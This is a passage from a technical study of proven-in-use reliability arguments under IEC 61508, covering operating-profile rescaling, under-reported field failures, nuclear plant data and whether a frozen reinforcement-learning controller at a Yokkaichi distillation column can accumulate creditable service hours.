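The correction handles a change in how often known conditions occur, but its main weakness is that it assumes everything within a class stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement for an identical profile therefore still applies, but it is more manageable because it applies within each class instead of to the plant as a whole. Someone still has to choose the classes, and an impact analysis is the natural way to do it.

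### Rescaling by the code that runs

Classes based on the program's structure avoid some of this guesswork. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, described a profile by how often each code segment executes.

The method begins with a bound for software whose faults engineers correct as soon as they appear. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it stays undetected for *T* tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This probability is small for frequent faults, which are usually found earlier, and for very rare ones, which seldom cause a failure. It is highest at λ = 1/(*T* + 1), where it is less than 1/(e*T*), with e about 2.718. A program that started with *N* faults therefore has a failure probability below *N*/(e*T*) on the next test. With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

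Bishop then assumed that a fault is equally likely to be in any line of code, and that it causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. If segment *j* contains *Lⱼ* of the program's *L* lines, and runs *qⱼ* times per test under the old profile and *q′ⱼ* times under the new one, the bound grows on average by a factor of

*S* = the sum of (*Lⱼ*/*L*) × (*q′ⱼ*/*qⱼ*) over all segments.

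A program might have a ten-line opening segment and two ten-line branches. If the tests ran each branch half the time, which Bishop calls "fair" testing, *S* is 1 regardless of how often the new plant uses each branch. If the tests ran one branch 99% of the time and the new plant uses both equally, *S* is about 17.

He tested the theory on a reactor trip program with 12 known faults, running it for 10,000 cycles on each of three input patterns. Switching from the pattern in which all values were equally likely to either of the others multiplied the bound by only 0.9 or 1.2. Switching from the pattern that favoured central values to the one that favoured extreme values multiplied it by 346. For this program and a second one with 28 known faults, the failure probabilities he calculated from the faults' measured rates stayed within the rescaled bounds. An ordinary plant's readings stay near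 the middle of their range for most of the year, so its record resembles the central pattern, which was the most sensitive to change.

An applicant cannot make operating experience fair in this sense, but use in several different profiles comes closer, as Bishop remarked in a 2013 reply to Ladkin and Leveson. This gives some statistical support to the field-experience clause that asks for ten different applications.

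The method would have missed the Ariane 5 fault. The conversion ran at much the same rate on every Ariane 4 flight, so its segment would have had a ratio near one. Only the value it received had changed. Bishop acknowledged that a segment can become more likely to fail without running more often. The calculation also requires access to the code and an estimate of the number of faults. It gives an average, which would be too low if the faults lay in the segments whose use grew most. Execution counts are probably more useful as a warning than as a bound. They can identify segments that ran in the new plant's simulation but never in the old plants, and the record provides no evidence about those segments.

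### Data that would settle a dispute

Suppose the supplier insists that the controller's record of 10⁷ hours applies to the new plant, and the buyer's assessor disagrees. They need the hours that the old plants spent in each condition, which the supplier may be able to recover from process logs, and an upper limit on how often the new plant will enter each one. Without these figures, they will make little progress by arguing over whether the plants are similar.

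The upper limit on a scenario's share of demands deserves more attention than the best estimate, especially for rare scenarios. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a scenario's estimated share is one demand in a million, but the true share could be higher by as much as one in 10,000. That small uncertainty can raise the bound about a hundredfold.

If the corrected bound is too high, the most efficient way to lower it is to run the controller longer in the rare condition. At 5% upset time, the controller needs 15,000 clean upset hours to meet the SIL 1 limit and already has 10,000. Ten test benches that reproduced upset conditions realistically could supply the other 5,000 in three weeks. SIL 2 would take 150,000 upset hours, and the same benches would need 19 months to supply the remainder. If the two sides could not agree on a forecast for the new plant, 300,000 clean hours in each condition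 would support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for any mixture of the two.

Testing demands takes even less effort. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests of the rare class reduce the bound from 0.051 to 0.0022, and 300 extra tests in all five classes keep it at 10⁻³ as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points. For a system with 50 very rare classes, they suggest at least five tests of each, which adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

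These figures mean little if the classes are wrong, so the two sides also need evidence about the software itself. They can run the old software on recorded or simulated data from the new plant and, if the supplier can provide access to the internal variables, compare the range of each one with the range it covered before. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault before launch. The supplier should also list the protective devices that surrounded the software in the old plants and say how often each one acted, which for the Therac-20 would have meant counting blown fuses.

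## Whether field records capture the failures that matter

The formulas for a failure-free record assume that someone recognised and recorded every dangerous failure, and that the software ran for the hours claimed. Mistakes on either point usually make the software look safer than it is. When fuses blew on the Therac-20 in Chicago, the failures were traced to software only after a physicist looked for a fault already known from another machine. An ordinary maintenance log would have listed them as electrical trouble.

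### How failures go missing

Redundancy hides some failures. If three controllers vote and one gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it and the plant keeps running. This can happen even when the controllers run identical programs, because they rarely sample their inputs at the same instant, so a timing fault may affect only one. A plant that records only failed trips is therefore measuring the reliability of the voted group rather than each controller. A diagnostic log may show the disagreement, but this helps an applicant only if someone reads and keeps the log.

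Other failures disappear when someone restarts the device. Analog Devices notes that people are used to tolerating software glitches, which are hard to reproduce, and that they often do not report failures with minor consequences. Systematic failures can also be hard to tell from random hardware failures. A technician who replaces a frozen circuit board and sees the controller start again will probably blame the board.

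Protection functions create a further difficulty because they rarely have to act. A trip program that would fail to respond to high pressure shows no fault while the pressure is normal. The engineering company Nuclear Automation Engineering warns that a defect of this kind can disable several redundant processors months apart, without anyone noticing until the plant needs them.

Counting hours instead of demands overstates the evidence in such a record. Suppose 1,000 trips have been in service for ten years, with one demand on each. The 87.6 million hours appear to support a dangerous failure rate below 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the SIL 3 band, but the 1,000 demands support only a probability of failure on demand of 3 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band.

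### Hours that the software did not run

Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 2,000 controllers and counts every hour of the following year as service, for a total of 17.5 million hours. One controller in ten is a spare on a shelf. The others run for two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, or 4,160 hours a year, so the true total is 7.5 million hours. If only half of the working controllers have the firmware version named in the claim, 3.7 million hours remain, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

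Some owners do not know that a device contains firmware, so they cannot keep a history of its versions. A European study of nuclear plants, summarised in NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), includes a case in which staff discovered embedded software in the relays controlling emergency diesel generators years after installation.

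In conference slides, the automation supplier Emerson tells plant owners to count operating hours only from the day they began recording failures. Suppose an owner installed 50 transmitters 16 years ago but has recorded failures for only the last four years. Counting from installation gives 7 million hours and a bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Counting from the start of recording gives 1.75 million hours and a bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which lowers the supported level from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The owner may also have replaced the worst units before recording began, leaving units that are better than average.

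### What partial reporting does to the bound

Suppose sites report each dangerous failure with probability *r*, independently of the others. Reported failures then follow a Poisson distribution with mean *r*λ*T* instead of λ*T*, so a record of *T* hours with no reported failures supports, at 95% confidence,

λ ≤ 3 / (*rT*).

Halving the share of failures that sites report therefore has the same effect as halving the hours. The table applies this to a record of 30 million hours.

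| Share of dangerous failures reported | Bound per hour, none reported | Bound per hour, one reported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The tenfold margin in IEC's printed figure of 30 million hours for SIL 2 happens to be just enough to cover sites that report only one dangerous failure in ten. An applicant who calculates from the upper edge of the band has no such margin. In the 2,000-controller example, if sites report one failure in five, the bound rises again from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the manufacturer can support only SIL 1.

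An average reporting rate can mislead an assessor, because people report some kinds of failure much more reliably than others. Suppose sites report 90% of the dangerous failures that also stop production, but only 5% of those that a restart clears. The assessor cannot tell from a clean record which kind the software is prone to, and so has to use 5%, for the same reason that an assessor has to use the largest ratio rather than the average when the operating profile changes.

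Under-reporting is a bigger problem when each fault rarely causes a failure. Suppose a program has 100 dangerous faults as rare as the rarest in Adams's 1984 IBM data, each causing an error on average once in 5,000 years of operation. If the program runs around the clock in 2,000 controllers, the fleet will have about 40 dangerous failures a year. If sites report one in ten, the manufacturer will hear of four, and there is a 94% chance that all four come from different faults. Each will look like an isolated glitch that nobody can reproduce, although the program's overall rate of dangerous failures is only low enough for SIL 1.

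### What the nuclear regulator's records contain

The suppliers who claimed between 2008 and 2010 that their software had run for four or five decades without a failure would have had to show what they counted as a failure, how they would have heard of one, and how software in use since about the 1960s had stayed the same while the computers running it changed. In working notes from the review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Loebl recorded that estimates of accident frequency may be credible only to within a factor of ten, or a hundred for very rare accidents. The notes contain no failure data from the suppliers and do not give the outcome of the review, so they are evidence that suppliers make such claims, but not of whether the claims are true.

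In a later study, also for NRC, Idaho National Laboratory examined whether American plant records could be used to calculate the reliability of digital controls. It searched two databases. One contains the event reports that plants must file by law. The other belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and also covers routine problems. Among 1,580 mandatory reports from 2016 to 2023, the analysts confirmed 43 digital failures, 20 of which involved software. In the industry database, for 1997 to 2023, they identified 636 possible digital failures, 178 of which involved software.

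Neither number can be turned into a failure rate. The industry database records running hours and demands for pumps, valves and generators, but not for software, and it does not link software to a particular device. Using the hours of the hardware connected to each failure would leave out every controller that never failed, and so would probably overstate the software's failure rate.

Plants also seldom established why a device had failed. The industry database lists no known cause for 61% of the software failures and 88.5% of the hardware failures. An applicant who counted only software failures with a known cause would leave out three in five software failures. Some failures recorded as hardware may have been software failures. Processors failed more often than any other component, and their failures included lock-ups, which a programming fault can also cause.

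The two databases give different counts for 2023, the most recent year. The mandatory reports include eight digital failures, equal to the highest annual count in the study. The analysts found only two in the industry database, its lowest annual count, although that database is supposed to be broader. At least six of the eight failures are therefore missing from the industry count. NRC's study suggests that the decline in the industry figures may reflect better design and maintenance, but late entries or different coding could explain it equally well. An applicant who relied on the industry database alone would see a clear improvement that the mandatory reports do not support.

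Voluntary reporting is a problem in aviation too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found 67 computer-related incidents among 86,682 aviation reports and estimated a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from about 336 million hours of service. Because reporting was voluntary, the NRC treats this rate as a lower limit. If crews and airlines reported only one incident in ten, the true rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

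A record of complete system failures can leave out defects that might disable a safety system, as a 2008 study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, shows. EPRI collected 504 events involving digital systems at American nuclear plants from 1987 to 2006 and had enough documentation to evaluate 322. Of these, 49 concerned safety systems, and 27 of the 49 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel. None of the 27 disabled a whole safety system, so a log of system failures would have included none of them. One of the defects, in an automatic self-test, could have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water under certain conditions.

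EPRI warned that its data also had the opposite bias, toward failures, because event reports rarely mention successes. Digital feedwater controls appeared several times in the list of failures, although anecdotal evidence suggested that they had made plants much more reliable. There were also too few real demands on safety systems to estimate how often those systems fail to act.

### Over a billion hours without a common-cause failure

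EPRI later studied field data on controllers that already had SIL certificates. According to *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, the controllers had run for more than 1.6 billion hours in total, and EPRI found no evidence that a software defect had made several of them fail together. *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022), an EPRI presentation, puts the total at more than 2 billion hours.

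At face value, 1.6 billion hours without a common-cause failure, in which one defect defeats several controllers, support a rate of such failures below 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the SIL 4 band. This rate would not count a defect that made a single controller fail dangerously. The hours also come from several products with different software, so no single program ran for all of them.

The relevant hours may be fewer still, because a common-cause failure can occur only where at least two controllers share a task. If every controller in the study had belonged to a group of three, the groups would have run for about 530 million hours, which would support a rate below 5.6 × 10⁻⁹. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that many process plants lack redundancy comparable to that of nuclear safety systems. It thought there were no common-cause failures probably because the applications varied,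 so different conditions triggered different defects at different times. Identical channels in a nuclear plant would not have that protection.

NRC's staff asked how the researchers had determined that no common-cause failure occurred, and why their method would have found one. The staff were right to ask, because finding no common-cause failures is good evidence only if the method would probably have detected any that occurred. NEI (2021) replied that it had rewritten the relevant section to justify relying on SIL 3 certification more broadly, which does not explain how the researchers would have recognised a common-cause failure.

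Even a satisfactory answer would have been of limited use to an applicant under Route 2S, because the makers had already designed these controllers to IEC 61508. A good record for them is mainly evidence that compliant development works.

### The case for structured collection

Process companies have tried to solve the problem by pooling data. NAMUR, a German-based association of companies that use automation in process plants, publishes a recommendation, NE 130, on selecting devices with a record of prior use. NAMUR's *NE 130 has been revised* (2023) says prior use has for decades been a very effective way to avoid systematic faults, especially where a device comes into contact with the process. Manufacturers and certificates usually cannot guarantee that a device suits the industry's wide range of conditions. For example, an owner might learn from ten years of use at the same plant whether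 a particular liquid will clog a pressure connection, which a certificate does not show.

NAMUR does not accept a supplier's label as a substitute for operating experience. Process Engineering's *Namur highlights 'proven-in-use' safety issue* (2010) reports NAMUR's warning that operators who buy a "proven-in-use" device must still make sure it suits their process.

A companion recommendation, NE 93, gives member companies a common method for collecting and analysing failures. NAMUR's *NE 093 has been revised* (2016) lists changes from the 2003 edition, including a new classification of failures, a method for estimating failure rates and a web-based reporting tool. Users of the tool must verify each fault before its final acceptance, and a company can compare its results with anonymous data from other members. Another recommendation, NE 192, sets out how to keep design assumptions, proof-test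 information and malfunction reports in one structure. NAMUR's *NE192 “Functional Safety Information Model” is newly published* says that keeping existing systems up to date takes a lot of manual work.

NAMUR concludes from the data that devices are often much more reliable than their manufacturers state, and that owners can therefore test them less often and run their plants for longer without interruption. It may well be right, since manufacturers have reasons to quote cautious figures, and thousands of devices in real plants are better evidence than a calculation. But the recorded failure rate would also be low if many failures went unreported. Less frequent testing also gives owners fewer chances to find hidden failures, so a company that extends its test intervals because of the data should check whether any low failure rate over the next few years is a result of the reduced testing.

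The tool calculates its main results separately for each measuring principle, such as pressure or temperature. This suits hardware, because transmitters that work in the same way tend to wear out in similar ways. For software, an applicant would have to separate the data by model and firmware version, which leaves far fewer operating hours for each claim. A Norwegian offshore reliability handbook that NRC reviewed warns that manufacturers' own failure rates often exclude systematic failures, which include those caused by software.

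These schemes are still the best available way to deal with missing data, but few plants are ready for them. Emerson describes the process industry's data collection as immature. It suggests that failure rates begin to be statistically useful at about a million operating hours. A million hours without a failure would support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is enough for SIL 1 if the record is complete.

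### What a trustworthy record contains

To deal with the errors described above, an owner needs several things besides The 61508 Association's minimum:

- a serial number for every device, including those that never failed, with the dates when it was in storage, in service and under repair
- running hours from the device's own counter where it has one, and a separate count of real demands and tests
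- the date of every change to the firmware or configuration
- every restart, every disagreement between redundant channels and every occasion when another protective device stepped in, even if nobody thought it important at the time
- the cause of each failure and the evidence for it, with unexplained failures counted against the software until someone shows otherwise
- an estimate of the share of failures that people report.

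Few companies have the last item, but an owner can estimate it by comparing the controllers' diagnostic logs with maintenance staff's failure reports. If the logs contain 30 failures and staff reported ten of them, the reporting rate is about one in three. With so few failures, the owner can be 95% confident only that the rate is at least 19%, so a cautious assessor would count about a fifth of the operating hours. Even that may be too many, because a failure that leaves a trace in a log is probably easier to notice than one that does not.

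## Whether a frozen learned controller can be proven in use

Even a complete service record is hard to interpret if nobody specified what the software should do in each situation. This is the usual difficulty with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. A frozen model is easier to assess than one that keeps learning, because its parameters do not change after release and all its hours of service belong to one version. An assessor can therefore judge it by the same conditions as hand-written code.

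### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and IEC proposed a way to classify such software in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sets no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover artificial intelligence (AI) and that some forbid it.

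The report distinguishes three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody yet knows of such methods.

One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, because engineers can review them like other code, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The class depends largely on whether an engineer can understand the parameters. A linear controller with a few coefficients may be Class I even if a machine-learning algorithm found them, provided engineers can analyse and verify the result.

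The report also grades how closely the technology is involved in safety. The examples below apply its levels to the reactor trip described earlier.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example | Learning permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | A network that decides when to trip the reactor | Before release only |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports suspect transmitters | Before release only |
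| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the trip logic | Before release only |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases | Before release only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A pressure controller whose errors place demands on the trip | Before release only |
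| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program that forecasts energy use | In service too |

At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the separation protects the safety function. At the other levels, Class II technology needs appropriate additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for Class III. The report presents this scheme only as an example.

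The report limits learning because, as its introduction warns, a model that keeps improving in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which undermines the testing. A controller that complies with this limit is frozen while it runs, as a proven-in-use argument requires. The report has clauses on drift, incident feedback and statistical evaluation, but none devoted to proven in use.

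### The third edition and TS 22440

IEC has added definitions of software technology classes I, II and III to Part 4 of the third edition of IEC 61508. The draft of Part 3 connects these classes with artificial intelligence, refers readers to TR 5469 and the newer ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, and includes all three classes in its scope. If the definitions match those in TR 5469, Part 3 will apply to a class of software for which nobody knows how to reduce the risk sufficiently.

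In the 2025 voting draft of the third edition, Part 3 covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. The draft's lists of changes to Parts 1 to 4 include no special rule on the operating history of learned software, so they neither exclude a frozen network from Route 2S nor relax the conditions for it. Unless the published text differs, an applicant will have to meet the same conditions on input combinations as for any other software.

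The draft has a section on gaining confidence in development tools from their usage history. A framework for training networks could plausibly count as such a tool, but a long record of use for the framework would not show that any particular network trained with it was safe.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the TS 22440 series, is meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. Its three planned parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and the examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards, so the series will supplement the conditions in IEC 61508. The published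 scope of the series covers properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, but does not mention operating history.

### A learned controller on a distillation column

A learned controller has operated part of a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm in 2018, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the highest reward.

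The controller adjusts two valves on a distillation column to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional control had not solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the companies introduced the controller in stages. They trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers checked its behaviour. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller began operating the valves directly only after those six months.

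The first trial of direct control ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system after almost a year of further operation. In 2026 a manager at ENEOS Materials said the system had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model.

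The table shows what these periods would support at 95% confidence if the controller ran continuously and never failed dangerously. The last two rows show what one unit would need for SIL 1.

| Record | Hours | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 840 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| One year | 8,760 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Four years | 35,040 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 10⁻⁵, the upper limit of SIL 1 |
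| 342 years | 3 million | 10⁻⁶, the rate behind the printed figure for SIL 1 |

Plant staff told Yokogawa that the controller's reliability was 100%. Four years without a failure are consistent with that figure, but also with a true rate of one dangerous failure every 16 months.

The hours may also not all belong to one model. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's account based on interviews with plant staff, reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The two accounts agree only if "same model" means something loose, such as the same algorithm, or if the announcement refers to a different shutdown. An assessor would have to exclude the 840 hours from the later version's record and find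 out whether that version had run unchanged ever since, as the staff were already working on another.

More installations would not necessarily help. Engineers trained this controller on a simulator of one particular column, so a controller for another column would normally be a different model with its own record. A supplier can therefore sell hundreds of learned controllers without building up a long record for any of them. About 34 plants running exactly the same model could collect 300,000 hours in a year, but only if their columns were nearly identical. Mass-produced devices can accumulate hours faster, since 1,000 copies of a sensor containing the same small network would reach 300,000 hours in under two weeks.

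### What a frozen network makes easier

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through a series of fixed calculations and stores nothing between one use and the next. If **w** stands for its frozen parameters and *x* for the current readings, its output is

*y* = *f*(*x*; **w**).

A frozen controller with no recurrence should always give the same output for the same readings on the same hardware and software. It therefore meets Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for stateless software better than an operating system does. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier inputs, so it needs either a reset or an argument that the influence of those inputs fades over time.

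Engineers can also copy a frozen network exactly, identify it by a checksum and replay old plant data through it without risk. Many owners of older controllers can do none of this because they have lost the source code or never recorded which version was running.

However, a stateless controller's successive outputs are not independent, because each valve setting changes the column, which changes the readings used for the next setting. Annex D's demand figures do not apply to these outputs, just as they did not apply to the Therac-25's treatments. An applicant therefore could not meet the SIL 2 figure of 3,000 demands by counting one decision every 15 minutes during the first Yokkaichi trial, even though that would give 3,360 successful decisions. Most of those decisions also concern a column in almost the same condition as 15 minutes earlier. Even hours count fully only if the plant's effects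 on later readings fade quickly compared with the time between failures.

A network also makes it harder to show that the record covers every kind of input. An engineer could sort the inputs of the hand-written trip logic into 27 combinations, but a network has no written branches to sort them by. Many networks are built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Each unit divides the space of possible inputs in two, so a layer of *n* units with *d* inputs can create at most

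C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*. Within each region the network follows a single linear rule. With three inputs and 64 units there can be 43,745 regions. With ten inputs there can be about 184 billion, which is far more than any plant could visit.

Not all of these regions matter, and neighbouring ones often have similar rules. Since the model is frozen, an engineer can run the whole log through it and list the regions the plant entered. As with Bishop's counts of how often each code segment runs, a region that appears in a simulation of the new plant but not in the log is a warning.

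### Recognising a failure without a specification

All the formulas can be used only if someone can tell a failure from a success. Morikawa and Matsubara consider it difficult to specify a machine-learning component's inputs and correct outputs clearly, and therefore to derive complete tests. That difficulty makes it hard to write the description the 2016 specification requires.

During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, several operators telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be acceptable, and the staff later said they could learn from them. But an operator who has learned to trust surprising moves may also accept a dangerous one, in which case nobody will record it as a failure.

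An owner can avoid part of the problem by specifying the result instead of each valve movement. The Yokkaichi model operates within 5% of the target level, which an instrument can measure. An applicant could define a dangerous failure as any excursion that would flood the column or run it dry if no other protective device acted. This is much easier than specifying every correct response of a network that recognises people in camera images. The lack of a written specification is therefore a weaker objection to a controller with a few measurable goals.

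Good plant results can still hide bad outputs from the model. At Yokkaichi, fixed rules limit what the model can do, and the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks remain active. If the model output an unsafe valve position and a rule blocked it, the column would stay steady and the production record would show no problem. The Therac-20's protective circuits hid a software fault in the same way. The applicant must either count every blocked output as a possible failure or make the claim for the model and its limits together, in which case the new plant must use identical limits.

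The published results also measure something other than safety. "No off-spec product" describes quality, and "no manual takeover" depends on what the operators noticed. "No model-related problems" doesn't specify who decided whether a problem was related to the model. These results are good reasons to keep using the controller, but a Route 2S claim would need a definition of dangerous failure and a count of such failures.

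### Drift while the model stays the same

The plant can still change after a model is frozen. Drift is a gradual change in the model's operating conditions after training. It can affect how often each condition occurs or which action is right in a given condition.

Bishop and Povyakalo's correction applies if only the frequencies of operating conditions change. Suppose a heat exchanger was partly blocked for 2% of a controller's 35,040 recorded hours, and is now partly blocked 20% of the time. That condition has become ten times as common, so the bound on the failure rate rises tenfold, from 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

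The correction fails if the right action has changed. Suppose deposits build up in the exchanger until a valve position that once supplied enough heat no longer does. The readings may resemble earlier ones, but the old response to them is now wrong. The set *F* of inputs on which the program fails has grown, although the program has not changed. An assessor who compared only the distribution of readings would see little difference.

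Hand-written controllers have this problem too, since engineers choose their settings for a particular plant. But with a simple feedback controller, an engineer can often calculate how much the plant can change before control becomes unstable. That margin is harder to calculate for a neural network, and a long operating record may show only that the plant has not yet reached it.

The Yokkaichi record gives some reassurance. The first trial took place entirely in winter, but over the following year the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock. A full year at one plant is stronger evidence than the same number of hours from twelve similar plants in January, because it covers a wider range of conditions. Similarly, the 1,000 sensors that reach 300,000 hours in two weeks would not yet have operated through a summer.

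To detect drift, an owner can compare recent readings with the training data, and the effect of each valve movement with the simulator's prediction. The second comparison is more useful for control because it can reveal a change in the plant that leaves individual readings within their normal ranges. If the difference exceeds an agreed limit, the older operating hours no longer represent the current use, and the applicant should stop counting them.

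### Rare states in training and in service

TR 5469 warns that training on more and more common cases can steer a model away from rarer but real ones, including safety-critical extreme conditions. A plant's service record has the same bias towards normal operation, so the controller is most likely to be wrong in the conditions for which the record provides the least evidence.

If a column spends 0.1% of its time in upset conditions, four years of service contain only 35 upset hours. If no failures occur in those hours, they support a failure rate below 8.6 × 10⁻² per upset hour, or one failure in 12 hours. Another four years of the same service would add only 35 more upset hours.

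The errors of a network trained mainly on normal operation are probably concentrated where the training data were thin, so Bishop's assumption that faults are spread evenly through the code has no reasonable equivalent for such a network. An estimate based on average performance would then be too optimistic for a less stable plant.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator can reduce this bias, because engineers can make the simulated column flood, cool or lose its feed as often as they like, both to train the controller and to test the frozen model. But engineers built the Yokkaichi simulator from data on the actual plant, and such data are usually scarcest for upsets. A controller can therefore pass thousands of simulated upsets and still fail in a real one that the simulator reproduces poorly. The few upsets in the service record are most useful for checking the simulator. If it reproduces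 them accurately, the assessor has a reason to give more weight to tests on other simulated upsets.

### Whether such hours should count

Morikawa and Matsubara argue that proven in use, which many safety standards already accept, should also be open to machine learning if the binary program and the processor stay identical and the record covers a year or more. They scored five safety strategies for cost and difficulty, with lower scores being better. Proven in use scored 5, tied for best with measuring the dangerous failure rate directly. A separate safety monitor and an assessment of the development process scored 7 each, and redundant learned components scored 11. Proven in use received three of its five points because it does not allow the developer to train the model further.

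Morikawa and Matsubara nevertheless considered direct measurement more practical. They adapt a rule for safety sensors, under which the share of outputs within a safe range must exceed

1 − *L*/*D*,

where *L* is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and *D* the number of times per hour that the function has to act. At SIL 3, with four requests an hour, no more than one output in 40 million may be unsafe. In their example, they assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, so a developer can estimate that share from far fewer measurements. But the estimate then depends on the shape of the distribution about 5.6 standard deviations from its centre, where the developer will have no data. A long service record at least includes some of the unusual errors that the normal curve leaves out.

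A more general argument for counting the operating hours is that the formulas do not depend on whether a person wrote the program or an algorithm trained it. They require a fixed program, a stable pattern of use and an accurate record of failures. An old controller whose documents have been lost may be harder to examine than a network whose owner has the parameters, the training data and the simulator. If assessors accept operating history for the old controller, they need a better reason to reject it for the network than that the network was trained.

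The better reasons for doubt concern the evidence required besides operating experience. Route 2S also calls for analysis and tests, and nobody knows which ones would be sufficient for a Class III model. The combined-evidence approach does not solve this problem, because few assessors could justify much prior confidence that a complex network has no dangerous fault. The 2016 conditions on input combinations are also hardest to meet for analogue readings, which make up most of a column controller's inputs.

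These reasons rule out proven-in-use claims for large networks with many inputs, at least for now. They are weaker for a small network with a few inputs, a measurable definition of failure and thousands of identical copies in similar use. Such a device might support a claim at SIL 1 or SIL 2, and an engineer could test much of its input range directly. The Yokkaichi controller is less suitable because only one plant runs it and four years of operation is far too short for SIL 1.

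### A smaller claim for the Yokkaichi record

ENEOS Materials does not need a SIL for this controller. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and operators can switch the model off and return to conventional control. The plant's manager said at Yokogawa's 2026 conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Under TR 5469, the controller is probably level C, because it is outside the safety function but can change how often the plant needs that function.

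Morikawa and Matsubara's separate-monitor strategy uses the same arrangement. Engineers develop the monitor to the SIL that the learned component would otherwise need, and can then treat the learned component as not safety-related. They must first show that the two are sufficiently independent, so that, for example, one faulty level transmitter cannot give both a false reading.

The owner still has to estimate how often the learned controller will place a demand on the safety function. If one unchanged version ran for all four years and never caused a demand, the record supports a rate below 0.75 demands a year at 95% confidence. That is within the limit of one a year for low-demand mode, although demands from other causes, such as a failed pump, count towards the same limit. The plant's interlock logs would show whether the controller caused any demands, but the companies have not published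 that count.

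## Whether an updated or retrained version inherits the record

Most software, like the Yokkaichi model, changes during its service life as engineers correct faults, close security holes and add functions. On a strict reading of IEC 61508, every new version starts with no operating hours, however small the change.

### Patches to hand-written software

Schäbe and Braband usually count a component with a corrected bug as a different component, for a statistical reason. A constant failure rate requires the process that triggers faults to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and changing the software breaks that condition. They suggest using a model with a varying failure rate instead. Salako and Zhao describe a large family of such models, called reliability growth models, which predict software failures as engineers find and fix faults. An applicant could use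 one to draw on operating hours from several versions. But reliability grows only if the fixes work and introduce no new faults, and fitting such a model requires a series of failures, which a safety-related record seldom contains.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, agree that after a change the old runs are no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict, but they think someone could reasonably call the rule "too Draconian". A small change can make software far less reliable, but this is rare. The old record is therefore still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

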